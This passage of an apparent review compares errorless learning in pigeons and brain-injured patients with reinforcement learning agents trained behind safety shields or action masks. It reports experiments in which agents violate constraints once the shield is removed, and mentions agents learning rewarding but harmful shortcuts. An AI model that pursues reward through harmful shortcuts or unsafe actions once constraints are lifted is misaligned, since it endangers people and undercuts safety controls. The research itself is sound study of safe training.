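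Terrace's flat line doesn't show what his birds had learned, just as a low collision count doesn't show whether a robot that stands still has learned to avoid collisions. Karpicke and Hearst could see what their birds had learned only because they gave the birds a reason to keep responding.

### Drugs and the end of reward

In 1963 Terrace also gave pigeons chlorpromazine, a tranquilliser, and imipramine, an antidepressant. Birds that had learned with errors then started pecking at S− again, while birds that had learned without errors continued to leave it alone. According to Damron, Terrace's explanation was that errors had made S− unpleasant to the birds, which kept them from pecking at it until the tranquilliser made it less unpleasant.

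That explanation is harder to accept if S− is inhibitory for errorless birds too, because the drugs should then have released their pecking as well. Errorless birds may have had less pecking to release, because they had never formed the habit. An errorful bird had pecked at green thousands of times before it stopped, and a drug that weakened its restraint could bring the habit back. If this is right, the comparison favours errorless training for a reason that has little to do with how well the animal understands S−. The same explanation would apply to some unshielded agents, which learn a rewarding but harmful shortcut before penalties train them to stop using it.

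A later experiment by Terrace, published in 1969, found a case in which errorless avoidance broke down, although the drug results may suggest that it is generally sturdy. He trained pigeons to peck at red and not at green, some with errors and some without, under two schedules of reward. Some birds could peck freely while red was on and got food only now and then. Others worked in separate trials and got food for every peck at red. Terrace then stopped all food but kept alternating the colours.

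When the food stopped, the errorless birds that were used to occasional food still left green alone, but those that had got food for every peck began to peck at green persistently for the first time. To find out whether the trial format or the reward schedule had caused the difference, Terrace trained more birds without errors in separate trials but rewarded only some of their pecks at red. These birds did not peck at green when the food stopped, so the reward schedule was responsible.

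This is perhaps the most useful of Terrace's experiments for the question of robustness. The birds that failed and the birds that kept avoiding green had all learned without errors, so their records with green could not have distinguished them. They differed in their experience with red. A bird that always gets food for pecking at red has never had the right response fail, and when it does fail, the bird tries something else. A bird that gets food only occasionally has already learned to keep pecking at red when no food comes. These birds kept avoiding green because some of their correct pecks had gone unrewarded in training, even though they had made no mistakes.

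A trainer who wanted robust avoidance could therefore let the learner fail at permitted actions while still keeping it from forbidden ones. It is unclear whether this applies to artificial agents, because an agent that stops learning after training will not change its policy when the rewards stop. An agent that keeps learning could change its policy and might start to explore actions it had previously avoided.

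### When S+ and S− change places

Several experimenters tested what the birds had learned by reversing the rule, so that the old S− now brought food and the old S+ did not. Marsh and Johnson (1968), in *Discrimination reversal following learning without "errors"*, trained pigeons with Terrace's procedure and then reversed the colours for five days. Most of the errorless birds never pecked at the old S− in that time, so they did not find out that it now produced food and did not learn the new rule.

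The errorless birds stopped pecking at the old S+ about as readily as a control group that had received food for every peck in its original training. Persistence with the old S+ therefore does not explain why they did not try the one response that would have earned food.

If pecking at S− stood for a harmful action, five days without a single peck would be an excellent result, because the birds had every opportunity to peck, no other source of food in the experiment, and no shield to stop them. But they would have behaved the same way if S− had never been harmful. Shields often forbid safe actions, as the cautious ones described earlier do, and an agent that had learned such a rule this thoroughly would never discover the mistake, because it would gather no evidence about the action it avoided.

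Later reversal studies found a smaller effect. *Reversal following Errorless Discrimination Learning* compared three pigeons introduced to S− late and at full strength with three introduced to it early and gradually. In the original training, all three birds in the late group made errors, while two of the three in the early group made none. After the reversal, the birds began pecking the old S− about equally quickly, except for one in the early group that took much longer. The study concluded that S− holds back later pecking more after errorless learning. The evidence for this is weak, because each group had only three birds and the difference came from one of them.

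In another experiment, pigeons had to judge how long a signal lasted. Pecking a red key on the left earned food after a two-second signal, and pecking a green key on the right earned food after a ten-second signal. One group learned by trial and error, while the other learned by an errorless method and made significantly fewer mistakes. When the experimenters swapped the two keys, both groups performed about equally well. They also performed alike when the signal lasted between two and ten seconds.

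Differences in task design may explain much of the disagreement. Marsh and Johnson's birds could respond to the reversal by doing nothing, which kept them from learning. A bird that has to choose between two keys will soon hit the newly correct one, however it was trained. The evidence suggests that errorless learners have trouble trying the newly correct response, but can adapt to the new rule once they do.

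### Frustration and the wish to escape

Terrace thought that unrewarded pecking made S− unpleasant, and that this explained both the errorful birds' agitation and their restraint. If so, a bird should work to get rid of S−. In studies by Mark Rilling and colleagues in 1969 and by Terrace in 1971, which Damron reviews, pecking a second key removed S− for a short time. Every bird learned to use it. Terrace showed that the birds pecked this key only when doing so removed S−, so they were not pecking at random out of frustration. They would peck five times for each break from S−.

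If every unrewarded peck makes S− a little more unpleasant, the birds that have made the most errors should take the most breaks. Rilling, Kramer and Richards tested this in 1973 with four groups of pigeons, introducing S− early or late and either gradually or at full strength. Across all the birds, the correlation between errors and breaks was 0.06, so differences in errors accounted for about 0.4% of the variation in how often birds took breaks. Terrace also did not find this relationship in his own data that year, and suggested that birds might differ in how well they tolerate frustration.

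The result rules out using the number of errors as a simple measure of how much an animal has come to dislike S−. Errors may still matter, because a few might be enough to make S− unpleasant, with further errors adding little.

Damron's own experiment tested another explanation, that the drop in reward matters more than the errors. It divided 25 pigeons equally into four experimental groups and a control group. The birds learned to tell a vertical amber line from one tilted by 30 or 60 degrees, and earned either 2.5 or 5 seconds at the food hopper. A second key gave them a five-second break. How unpleasant the birds found S− depended on how much food they lost when it appeared and on how different the two lines were. This agrees with Karpicke and Hearst's view that animals learn about S− from its relation to food.

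Two experiments from 1972 that Damron cites also count against the idea that errors are what matters. Birds that learn with errors usually start to peck faster at S+, an effect called behavioural contrast. Terrace attributed this to the birds pecking less at S−. The 1972 experimenters used free food to make birds peck less during one stimulus without reducing their food supply. The birds did not peck faster during the other stimulus.

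Grusec's 1968 experiment is closer to the problem of teaching a learner about danger. Grusec trained two groups of pigeons to distinguish a rewarded colour (S+) from an unrewarded one (S−), one group with errors and the other without, then measured which colour the birds pecked at most. The birds trained with errors pecked most at a colour further from S− than S+ was, as if they were leaving a margin. This effect, called a peak shift, was almost absent in the birds trained without errors.

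Grusec then gave half of each group electric shocks while S− was on, whatever the birds were doing. When tested again, the shocked errorless birds showed a substantial peak shift, and the shocked errorful birds showed a larger one than before. The birds without shocks had hardly changed. An animal that has made almost no mistakes can therefore still learn to avoid S− if something bad accompanies it. Because the shocks did not depend on pecking, the birds could learn from them that S− was bad, but not that pecking at it was. An informed shield, by contrast, penalises the agent for a particular proposal.

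The milder emotional effects of errorless training are still a reason to use it. *Calibrating canines*, a paper on a standard practice odour for detection dogs, recommends starting with a strong target odour and fading in the other smells so that the dog makes few or no false alerts. It lists less frustration among the benefits. It also notes that the trainer must be able to control the strength of the stimulus for fading to work. Explosives such as TNT give off so little odour that a trainer may have no strong version to start from.

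### Arranging for no errors, and blocking them

Terrace's pigeons could peck at the green key at any time. In a 1974 paper, *On the nature of non-responding in discrimination learning with and without errors*, he examined what pigeons do during S− instead of pecking, a question that makes sense only because they were free to peck, sit still or turn away. By the last stage of fading, green was at full strength and nothing prevented the birds from pecking it. An error-free record at that stage is therefore evidence about the bird, unlike the error-free record of an agent behind a perfect shield.

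In a pigeon experiment with an actual shield, the experimenter might slide a transparent cover over the key whenever it turned green. The bird could still learn that green means no food, which on Karpicke and Hearst's account would make green inhibitory to some extent. But it would also be forming a habit of pecking the same key during red, and since nothing would oblige it to stop when the colour changed, it might peck at the cover throughout green. Removing the cover could then lead to many errors, as happened in Terrace's late groups when their habit of pecking at red carried over to green. The comparison is inexact, because those groups had never seen green before, whereas the bird with the cover would have seen it many times.

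If a cover blocked the key, the pigeon could still try to peck it and would find that this achieved nothing. To the pigeon, that may be much the same as pecking an open key and getting no food. The two are similar because the only penalty is missing food. If pecking at green gave the bird a shock, the cover would prevent it from learning that the peck was dangerous and not just useless, as a plain block does for an agent.

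Unrewarded pecks are also a poor stand-in for harm because they have almost no bad consequences for a pigeon. The errorful birds had only a weak reason to stop, and they made thousands of errors before they did. An unshielded baseline agent that loses a large amount of reward in each crash gets a much stronger signal. The errorful birds' relapses, under drugs or in occasional bursts, may therefore be weak evidence about learners whose errors seriously harm them.

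The birds also had no incentive to peck at green, because doing so was never rewarded. Harmful actions, by contrast, are often attractive because they save time or earn reward, such as cutting a corner close to a cliff. In the reversal experiments, pecking at the old S− was rewarded, but a bird could learn this only by trying it, and most of Marsh and Johnson's birds never did. None of these experiments tested whether a bird trained without errors would avoid pecking at an S− when it knew that pecking would be rewarded.

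The way experimenters sorted the birds is also a problem, because a trainer can only make errors more or less likely. Fading does not work on every bird, and one early bird in the small reversal study did make errors. If an experimenter trains a group by fading and then counts only the successes as errorless, those birds may have been less inclined to peck at unfamiliar things from the start. They would make few errors in training and would also be slow to try the old S− after a reversal, even if the training itself had made no difference. Comparing all the birds trained by one method with all the birds trained by the other would avoid this, but the errorless group would then include some birds that made errors.

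## Clinical trials and laboratory studies with people

Within a few years of Terrace's first pigeon experiments, teachers were using errorless methods with children who had learning difficulties. In the 1990s, psychologists began trying them with people who had lost much of their memory through injury or illness. A therapist who guides a patient's every move is more like a shield than anything in Terrace's experiments, because the therapist prevents errors and can later stop helping.

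### Learning words with and without guessing

Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson published the best-known experiment in 1994. They compared 16 people with amnesia to groups of healthy young and older adults. The experimenter gave the first two letters of a word, such as "QU", which many words start with. In the errorful condition, participants guessed, usually wrongly, before they heard the answer. In the errorless condition, the experimenter gave the answer straight away.

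All three groups remembered more words after errorless learning, and the people with amnesia gained the most, as Gopi, Wilding and Madan (2022) recount in *Memory rehabilitation*. Every one of the 16 people with amnesia did better without guessing, according to Page, Wilson and colleagues, in *What is the locus of the errorless-learning advantage?*

Page and colleagues used almost the same method with 23 people who had lasting memory impairments after head injuries, strokes, encephalitis and other illnesses. Fourteen had moderate impairments, and the other nine had severe ones and could recall nothing of a short story after a delay.

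In the errorful condition, the experimenter might say that the word had five letters and began with WA. The participant made up to three guesses, then heard the right word and wrote it down. If a guess was right, the experimenter switched to a different word so that the participant still made an error. In the errorless condition, participants heard each word immediately and wrote it down. Participants went through 12 words three times in each condition, with about a week between conditions.

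The experimenter then gave the first two letters again. For half the words, participants had to say the first suitable word that came to mind. For the other half, they had to recall the word they had written down. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 20 people, seven of whom had taken part in the first. The table gives the average number of correct words out of six.

| Memory impairment and question | Experiment 1, errorful | Experiment 1, errorless | Experiment 2, errorful | Experiment 2, errorless |
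|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, first word that comes to mind | 0.80 | 2.22 | 0.60 | 2.50 |
| Severe, word written down | 0.67 | 1.89 | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| Moderate, first word that comes to mind | 1.07 | 2.86 | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| Moderate, word written down | 1.21 | 3.29 | 1.80 | 2.10 |

Healthy people correctly guessed about 9% of the words in a similar list by chance, without ever having seen them, which would be roughly 0.5 out of six. After guessing, the severely impaired group scored only slightly higher than that, although they had heard and written down every correct word three times. They scored about three times as high without guessing, but still missed more than half the words.

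### Why people with amnesia repeat their errors

Baddeley and Wilson's explanation depends on the distinction between explicit and implicit memory. Explicit memory is the conscious recollection of an earlier event. Implicit memory is the effect of an earlier event on what a person does now, whether or not they recollect it. Someone who has just said "water" is more likely to think of that word when they next see WA, even if they have forgotten saying it.

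Saying a wrong word makes it come to mind more easily, just as saying the right word does. A healthy person can remember that the word was wrong and reject it. People with severe amnesia often cannot, so they can't tell their wrong guesses from the right answer. If three wrong words and one right word came to mind equally easily, the person would be right only one time in four.

Hunkin, Squires and colleagues (1998) disputed this in *Are the benefits of errorless learning dependent on implicit memory?*, arguing that preventing errors helps whatever explicit memory a patient still has. After errorful or errorless learning, their participants took two tests. One, meant to measure explicit memory, asked them to recall a word from its first two letters. The other, meant to measure implicit memory, asked them to fill in a fragment such as "– – T – S –" with any word that fitted. Errorless learning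 gave better results only on the first test, and scores on the two tests did not correlate.

Page and colleagues found a flaw in the fragment test. A participant learning "artist" might have guessed "arches" and "arrows" first, but neither word fits the fragment. The earlier errors could not compete with the right answer, so the test could not have detected any harm from them.

They also questioned the logic of attributing the errorless advantage to explicit memory. Patients with enough explicit memory to recall which words had been errors could reject them, so errorful learning would do no harm. To produce the advantage, explicit memory would have to be good enough to bring the old errors to mind but too vague to identify them as errors. In practice, such memory would be hard to tell apart from implicit memory.

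Their second experiment tested whether patients could recognise their own errors. Participants saw a mixture of words and said which ones they had written down earlier. After errorful learning, the moderately impaired group wrongly accepted 76% of their own earlier guesses but 11% of unrelated new words. The severely impaired group accepted 50% and 9%, respectively. Part of this confusion arose because the guesses began with the same letters as the right answers. Even after errorless learning, when the misleading words were other people's guesses, the moderately impaired group accepted 37% of them and the severely impaired group accepted 26%.

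In another task, participants rated some words for pleasantness and others for how easily they could picture them. Later, for each word they recognised, they had to say which of the two kinds of rating they had given it. The severely impaired group was right 60% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. The moderately impaired group was right 68% of the time and a healthy comparison group 91%.

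In the second experiment, the severely impaired group benefited from errorless learning at least as clearly as the moderately impaired group, which is hard to explain if the benefit requires explicit memory. The first experiment showed weak signs of the opposite pattern, so the results do not rule out some contribution from explicit memory. Either way, the explanation is that errors do harm because the learner cannot later tell them from correct answers.

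### From word lists to everyday tasks

Clinicians wanted to know whether errorless learning worked for things patients needed to learn, not just five-letter words. In *Errorless learning in the rehabilitation of memory impaired people*, Wilson, Baddeley and colleagues (1994) followed up a group experiment with studies of five individual patients, who learned things such as people's names, facts about where they were, and how to programme an electronic memory aid. Errorless learning worked better for each of them.

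The benefit depended on the task. Jonathan Evans and colleagues, including Wilson, compared the two methods in nine experiments published in 2000. Errorless learning helped patients recall names when they were given the first letter. It did not help them learn routes or program an electronic organiser, which required them to recall new associations deliberately. Patients with severe amnesia benefited more than those with milder problems, though perhaps only when the test came soon after learning.

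Kessels and de Haan (2003), in *Implicit learning in memory rehabilitation*, pooled the available studies of people with amnesia and found a large benefit from errorless learning. They found no significant benefit from vanishing cues, a related method in which the teacher gives as many letters of a word as the learner needs and then removes them one at a time.

Vanishing cues is similar to phasing out a shield, and it can leave people with knowledge they can use only in the form in which they learned it. Gopi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with memory impairments learned computer terms this way, such as "loop" for a repeated portion of a program. When the experimenters reworded the definitions, the patients needed letter cues for significantly more words than healthy participants did.

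Other work with amnesic patients has found similarly narrow learning. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* (Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues, 2015) reviews studies of a memory disorder usually caused by alcoholism and a lack of vitamin B1. One patient learned a procedure for squaring two-digit numbers and could apply it as fast as healthy people. But he could not describe the procedure or handle numbers that needed an exception to it, and a test on ordinary numbers would not have revealed either problem.

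Early evidence favoured errorless learning for people with dementia. *The benefits of errorless learning in mild cognitive impairment*, a thesis that pooled ten studies of dementia and the milder memory loss that can precede it, found a moderate benefit but called the results tentative. Later, in a much larger trial by Sebastian Voigt-Radloff and colleagues (2017), 161 people with mild to moderate dementia relearned everyday activities of their own choosing at home, half by errorless learning and half by trial and error. Both groups improved and were still better six months later, but the errorless group did no better than the other.

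Structured practice may have mattered more than the prevention of errors. The result of an error is also often visible in everyday activities, unlike in word lists. Someone who forgets to put water in a coffee machine gets no coffee, and can learn that something went wrong without remembering what the therapist said.

### Training people to catch their own errors

A patient who performs well with a therapist present may perform badly alone. Ownsworth, Fleming and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of error-based and errorless learning*, suggested that errorless learning often fails to carry over to new tasks because patients rely on the therapist to anticipate and prevent their errors. They had seen something similar in an earlier study of individual patients, in which one man practised cooking while a therapist corrected his errors. His error rate did not change significantly, but he came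 to rely more on the therapist to check and correct his work.

This is close to shield dependence, though one case cannot show how common it is. Ownsworth and colleagues therefore planned a randomised trial to compare errorless learning with what they called error-based learning, in which therapists let errors happen and teach patients to notice and correct them.

Ownsworth, Fleming and colleagues (2017) reported the results in *Do People With Severe Traumatic Brain Injury Benefit From Making Errors?* The 54 participants were adults who had suffered severe brain injuries, on average about three years earlier. All had difficulty planning and controlling their behaviour, which psychologists call executive impairment. People with such injuries often overestimate their abilities and fail to notice mistakes, including dangerous ones such as misusing a stove.

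Each participant had eight weekly 90-minute sessions at home with an occupational therapist. In the first four, they learned to cook a stir-fry. In the other four, they worked on an activity related to their own goals, such as running errands in a shopping centre or finding material in a library.

In the errorless group, the therapist demonstrated each step while describing it aloud, and the participant copied it. The therapist watched for signs of an impending error and prevented it with a word, a gesture or physical guidance. If an error happened anyway, the therapist immediately showed the correct action and the participant repeated it. The therapists gradually reduced the demonstrations and physical guidance but gave verbal cues throughout.

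In the error-based group, the therapist first made deliberate errors while cooking, and the participant had to find them by checking the recipe. Participants then predicted where they might go wrong and learned a routine of stopping to check their work. When they made an error, the therapist waited up to ten seconds for them to notice it. If they did not, the therapist asked them to stop and check where they were, and gave a more specific hint only if that failed. Before the fourth session, participants watched a video of themselves cooking.

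About a week after the last session, an assessor visited the participants at home without knowing which training they had received. The participants had to bake a chocolate cake and make an omelette on their own, with no therapist to prevent errors. They had not practised either dish in training. The assessor counted errors of five types, such as missing steps.

Before training, participants made an average of about 48 errors on this task. After training, the errorless group averaged 42.6 errors and the error-based group 36.3, about 15% fewer. Both averages are adjusted for education and for each person's errors before training. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1 to 11.7 errors, so the true advantage could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

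The errorless group had also improved by about five errors. Some of what they learned may have carried over to the new dishes, or they may have improved only because they were taking the cooking test for the second time. Without an untrained group, the trial could not distinguish between these explanations. It also did not score participants making the stir-fry without a therapist, so we cannot tell from the errorless group's result on the cake and omelette how well they had learned the dish they practised.

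The two groups did not differ significantly on a very different task, planning a route around a zoo on a map while following a set of rules. Learning to catch errors in a kitchen apparently helped with other cooking but not with planning in general.

Ownsworth and colleagues measured self-awareness as the difference between participants' ratings of their own abilities and their caregivers' ratings of them. Before training, the caregivers' totals were about 10 points lower on average. After training, the gap was still about 10 points in the errorless group but had shrunk to 6 in the error-based group. Caregivers also rated the error-based group as more competent in daily life.

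Six months later, the groups no longer differed on either measure. The gap in self-ratings had widened slightly, to 7 points, in the error-based group and narrowed from 10 to 6 in the errorless group. The errorless participants may have learned about their limitations from mistakes in daily life once the therapist had gone. Nobody repeated the cooking test, so it is unknown whether the error-based group kept its advantage on it.

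Depression, anxiety and stress all fell in the errorless group during training and did not change significantly in the other group. But the direct comparison between the groups was not significant, so this is weak evidence that making errors is bad for people's mood.

The trial also had fewer participants than the 123 that Ownsworth and colleagues had calculated they needed. They tested ten outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons. The result for cooking errors is more credible than the others because they had named it as the main outcome in advance.

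A more serious problem is that the two forms of training differed in much more than errors. The error-based group also learned a checking routine, watched themselves on video and had more opportunities to recall the steps of a task from memory. Practising recall improves memory even without errors. The trial therefore supports the training as a whole, but cannot show that the errors themselves helped.

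### When brain-injured patients have to find their own errors

A trial in the Netherlands found the opposite with similar patients. Bertens, Fasotti and colleagues (2013) describe its design in *A randomized controlled trial on errorless learning in goal management training*. Goal management training teaches people with executive impairments to divide a complex task into steps and keep track of them. They planned to recruit 64 patients, who would each choose two everyday tasks, such as cleaning a bathroom or sorting the post.

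Half the patients learned their tasks without errors. Therapists used written instructions, cue cards and demonstrations, and removed the cues once the patient could carry out the steps without hesitation. In the last two sessions, patients also learned to check each step after completing it. The other half had the conventional training, in which they worked out the steps themselves. The therapist did not intervene when they made mistakes or hint at a solution, and gave feedback only afterwards.

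Bertens and colleagues published their results in 2015. Patients were filmed before and after treatment, and the errorless group improved more at their chosen tasks, by 0.74 standard deviations, a fairly large difference. Patients and therapists also judged that the errorless group had come closer to their goals.

The Dutch patients performed the tasks they had practised, while the Australian patients cooked dishes that were new to them. An errorless method can produce a better routine for a fixed task and still prepare people less well for a variation on it. In the terms used for shields, the Dutch trial was closer to a shield-off test on familiar tasks, and the Australian trial was closer to a test under changed conditions.

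The two trials also treated errors differently. In the Australian trial, therapists made sure that patients noticed each error and worked out how to correct it. In the Dutch trial, patients in the conventional group had to detect errors for themselves, which executive impairment makes difficult. Bertens and colleagues had predicted that this group would do worse because repeating an unnoticed error strengthens it, as repetition does for any other action.

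Both results can be right. Patients did worse when they were left alone with their errors than when they were kept from making them, but they did better, at least on a related task, when a therapist taught them to find and correct their errors. A trial could separate the effects of making errors and learning to check for them by testing every combination of errors allowed or prevented and checking taught or not taught, but neither of these trials did so.

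### Guessing and correction in people with intact memory

If errors are harmful because people can't identify them, people with healthy memories should suffer less from them and might even benefit. Experiments on guessing support this in some circumstances.

In 2009, Nate Kornell and colleagues asked healthy adults to learn pairs of loosely related words, such as "whale" and "mammal". For some pairs, participants had to guess the second word from the first before they saw the answer. For others, they saw both words from the start. Participants later remembered more of the pairs for which they had guessed, although their guesses were nearly always wrong and they had spent less time looking at the right answers.

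One explanation is that guessing brings related knowledge to mind, and the right answer then connects with it. Someone who guesses "ocean" has already been thinking about whales when "mammal" appears. Barbie Huelser and Janet Metcalfe found in 2012 that guessing helped only when the two words were related, as this explanation predicts.

Metcalfe's 2017 review, *Learning from Errors*, concluded that making errors generally helps healthy learners as long as they then receive the correct answer. It also described a finding that people are more likely to correct an error they were confident about than one they were unsure of. A confident person is surprised to be wrong, and so pays more attention to the correction. If errors simply strengthened themselves, confident errors should be the hardest to correct.

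But healthy people do not always learn better by making errors. In Baddeley and Wilson's experiment, even the young adults did better without them. *The Development of a Pilot App Targeting Short-Term and Prospective Memory* describes another comparison in which errorless learning helped young and older adults equally. *Functional network activity during errorless and trial-and-error color-name association learning* (Yamashita, Shimokawa and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which trial and error instead had stronger and longer-lasting effects, in people in their twenties and in patients with early dementia.

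The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. Letters such as "BL" give a learner no reason to prefer "blind" to "bleak", so a wrong guess adds a competing answer without any useful knowledge, but a guess about a related word has some connection to the answer. The same difference might apply to physical errors. A driver who brakes too late learns something about how long the car takes to stop, while a person who picks the wrong switch from four unmarked ones learns only that it was wrong.

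*Errorless and errorful learning modulated by transcranial direct current stimulation* (Hammer, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2011) examines how healthy people deal with competing errors. The 36 young participants either guessed a word from its first three letters and then heard the answer (errorful learning), or heard the word at once and used it in a sentence (errorless learning). They recognised the words more accurately after errorless learning, and responded in about 0.86 seconds, compared with 1.01 seconds after errorful learning.

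Some participants also received a weak electric current through the scalp that tends to reduce activity in part of the left prefrontal cortex, a region that helps people control what they retrieve from memory. They remembered less after errorful learning with this current than with a sham treatment, but their memory after errorless learning did not change.

That fits the idea that errors create extra work at recall, because the person has to reject the wrong words that come to mind. Interfering with that work made errors more harmful to memory and had no effect when there were no errors to reject. But the effect was modest, and the opposite current, which should have increased activity in the region, did not significantly improve memory.

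### Errors in training for new tasks

Outside the laboratory, some trainers encourage people to make errors. In error management training, learners explore a computer program or another system with little guidance, and the trainer tells them that errors are a natural and useful part of learning. Researchers usually compare these learners with people who follow detailed instructions designed to prevent errors.

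Nina Keith and Michael Frese combined 24 studies of this method, with 2,183 participants, in a 2008 meta-analysis. Overall, people who had trained with errors did better by 0.44 standard deviations. The benefit appeared only after training, so anyone who compared the two groups during the training sessions would have missed it.

The benefit was also larger when the test differed more from the training. It was 0.20 standard deviations on tasks similar to those in training and 0.80 on tasks that required a new solution. The two brain-injury trials had the same pattern, with preventing errors working well on practised tasks and less well on new ones.

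Keith and Frese found that both exploration and the encouragement of errors contributed to the effect. People who explore see more of the system, including states they would have avoided by following the instructions, and they practice getting out of those states. The program that learned to race by copying a human's laps lacked this experience. Encouragement probably works by keeping learners from becoming discouraged or distracted when something goes wrong, and it has no obvious counterpart in an artificial agent.

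The errors in these studies were minor and reversible. A trainee who deleted a paragraph, for example, could restore it and try again. Training people this way on a live power station would be dangerous, and the results do not imply that an agent needs to experience serious accidents.

### Physical guidance that is later withdrawn

Studies of movement most closely match the situation of an agent behind a safety filter. A teacher or a device can guide a learner's arm to the right place, so that it ends up there even if the learner tries to move it wrongly.

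In 1994, Carolee Winstein and colleagues tested physical guidance with people who were learning to move an arm to a target position. Those who were guided very often were highly accurate during the guidance, but once it stopped they were less accurate than people who had been guided only some of the time, or who had moved unaided and then found out how far off they were.

Motor-learning researchers explain this with the guidance hypothesis, which holds that constant help becomes part of the skill. The learner does not need to judge where the arm is or work out how to correct it, because the guidance keeps the arm on course. With intermittent help, the learner has to do both on the unguided attempts, and feels the right movement on the guided ones.

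This study is the most direct evidence from people for shield dependence, and it favours phasing out a shield over keeping it on until the end of training. But the people who had less guidance also made more errors, so the study does not show that anyone can learn an accurate movement without ever missing. Those extra errors may be why reducing the guidance helped.

Small errors in the task were also informative. Someone who stops five centimetres short learns both that the movement was wrong and how to change it. Many safety violations are less informative. A robot that has fallen down a staircase may learn that it should not have been there, but not which of its last ten movements it should have changed.

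### Which learners an artificial network resembles

The studies differ in their methods and sometimes in their results, but most are consistent with the view that errors help learners who can notice and correct them and harm those who cannot. People with amnesia may hear that a guess is wrong, but they later forget this and keep the habit of giving that answer. People with executive impairments may not notice their errors, but a therapist can teach them to check for mistakes. Healthy learners can usually notice and correct their errors, though even they may do better without errors when they can learn nothing from a wrong guess.

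It is unclear whether an artificial network is more like a learner with intact memory or one with amnesia. An unshielded agent resembles a learner with intact memory in one respect, because a penalty for a crash makes it less likely to repeat the error. In people with amnesia, making an error makes them more likely to repeat it, whatever the consequences.

But the algorithm learns only from what the reward measures. In Yang and colleagues' robot environment, the penalty for a collision was far smaller than the reward a step of progress could bring. If a risky move gains more reward than it loses, the update can make that move more likely, much as a person with amnesia becomes more likely to repeat a guess that nobody corrected. A network that learned by imitating a record of its own behaviour would also reinforce its errors if nobody had marked them.

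A network's memory also doesn't divide neatly into implicit and explicit parts. Its weights resemble implicit memory because past training changes what the network does without leaving a record of the occasion. Many agents that learn value estimates also store their past steps and rewards, and train on them repeatedly. This store records which actions turned out badly, but the training algorithm uses it, not the policy, and engineers usually don't include it when they deploy the agent.

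An agent whose weights no longer change after training cannot correct itself as Ownsworth and colleagues' participants did in their kitchens. The participants had learned a general routine for finding errors, which they could apply to a cake they had never baked. A penalty for a particular crash teaches an agent to value a particular action less. This lesson may generalise to similar situations, but it does not by itself give the agent a habit of checking for errors. The agent would have to learn that habit separately, for instance in a task that rewarded it for noticing and undoing its own mistakes.

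The comparison is also uncertain for the errorless groups, because their teachers do more than prevent errors. They tell the learner the answer or demonstrate the right movement, and a mask does neither. A safety filter comes closer because it supplies a safe action, but the agent learns from that action only if the algorithm trains it to copy the correction. An informed shield gives the agent a signal that the action it was about to take was wrong, which patients in the errorless groups rarely received.

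People also bring a lifetime of knowledge to these experiments. Patients with severe brain injuries could look for a therapist's mistakes in a recipe in their first session of error-based training, because they already knew what cooking was supposed to achieve. A network that starts from random weights has no such knowledge and can't recognise an error until its training defines one. If a network has already learned from a large amount of human experience, it might recognise errors without that definition, and may therefore need to make fewer of its own.

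## Reinforcement learning agents tested after the shield is removed

Between 2020 and 2022, three groups of researchers trained agents behind a shield, switched it off and measured what the agents did. Their results seem to conflict. In a strategy game, the agents kept part of their skill and mostly did far better than agents trained with penalties. Compared with unshielded baselines, shield-trained agents were less safe in Snake but safer in six tasks where the agent could not see everything. Two tests from 2026 help to explain the differences, which depend as much on the baselines as on the shields.

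### A strategy game without its mask

Huang and Ontañón first posted their removal experiment in 2020, alongside the proof that a masked action's score gets no gradient. They used a simple strategy game on a square grid. A worker earns one point for harvesting a resource and another for carrying it back to base. An episode lasts at most 200 steps. At each step, the agent chooses the square of the unit to command, then the type of action and details such as the direction.

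Usually only two squares, the worker's and the base's, hold a unit that the agent can command. A random choice would hit one of them 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.35% of the time on the largest. The mask removed the useless squares but did not cover the other details of a command, so the agents could still make mistakes with those and learn from them.

Other agents trained without a mask and lost 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid command. The table gives averages over four training runs.

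| Map | Return with mask | Return after mask removed | Return of best penalty-trained agents | Commands to useless squares after mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 40 | 81 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 0.5 | 137 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 1.0 | 166 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 0.5 | 151 |

Huang and Ontañón concluded that agents trained with a mask can still behave usefully to some extent after it is removed, and the agents' returns support this. On the largest map, the agents picked a usable square about one time in four, compared with one in 290 for random choice.

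The last column is less encouraging, because it counts the actions the mask used to prevent. The game discards an invalid command and the agent only loses a turn, so an agent could waste 151 of its 200 turns and still collect 17 points. If each of those commands had caused a crash, almost every episode would have ended within a few steps.

When the penalty was 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty-trained agents learned to avoid invalid commands without a mask, sending an average of 0.02 or fewer to empty squares on every map. But on the three larger maps they collected one point or less. They seldom found a reward while exploring, and the largest penalty seemed to discourage them from exploring at all. Masked training produced higher returns than penalties but more violations.

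The agents may have learned as much on the larger maps, despite the decline there. Suppose training raises the score of the worker's square 5 points above all the others. With 16 squares, the softmax gives the worker's square a probability of 91%. With 576 squares, it gives 21%, because the other squares' small probabilities add up. Removing a mask is therefore riskier when it covered many actions, even if each one is unlikely.

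### Complete collapse in larger games

Zabounidis and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 with three kinds of network. In Craftax, the game with 43 actions, agents trained with a mask scored between 30.4 and 45.6 while they had it. Without it, they scored −0.9 with all three networks. Agents that never had a mask scored between 26.9 and 43.9.

The same thing happened in a much easier game, where the agent has to open doors along a corridor. Masked and unmasked agents both scored 0.9 to 1.0 in training, close to the maximum, but the masked agents' scores fell to between 0.1 and 0.3 without the mask.

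The researchers also compared each network's internal representations of states where an action was valid with those of states where it was invalid. In masked agents, the correlation between the two stayed at roughly 0.8 to 1.0 throughout training. For the action of opening a door, the network barely distinguished a corridor from a doorway, because the mask had always blocked that action in corridors. During the test, the agents also sampled from their probabilities instead of taking the top-scoring action, so every untrained score could affect every step.

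Masked training therefore did better than the unmasked baseline in one study and worse in the other. The length of training may explain much of this difference. Huang and Ontañón trained each agent for 500,000 steps, whereas the unmasked agents in Craftax needed more than 100 million frames to recover from learning to avoid the staircase action. A researcher who stopped them early would have concluded that training without a mask does not work.

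Invalid moves in Craftax mostly waste time, so this experiment doesn't measure harm either. Gadipudi and colleagues simulated robots that could hit one another, and found a different kind of failure. The robots that collided in 98.3% of episodes without their filter all still reached their goals, so they had learned the task but not how to avoid collisions.

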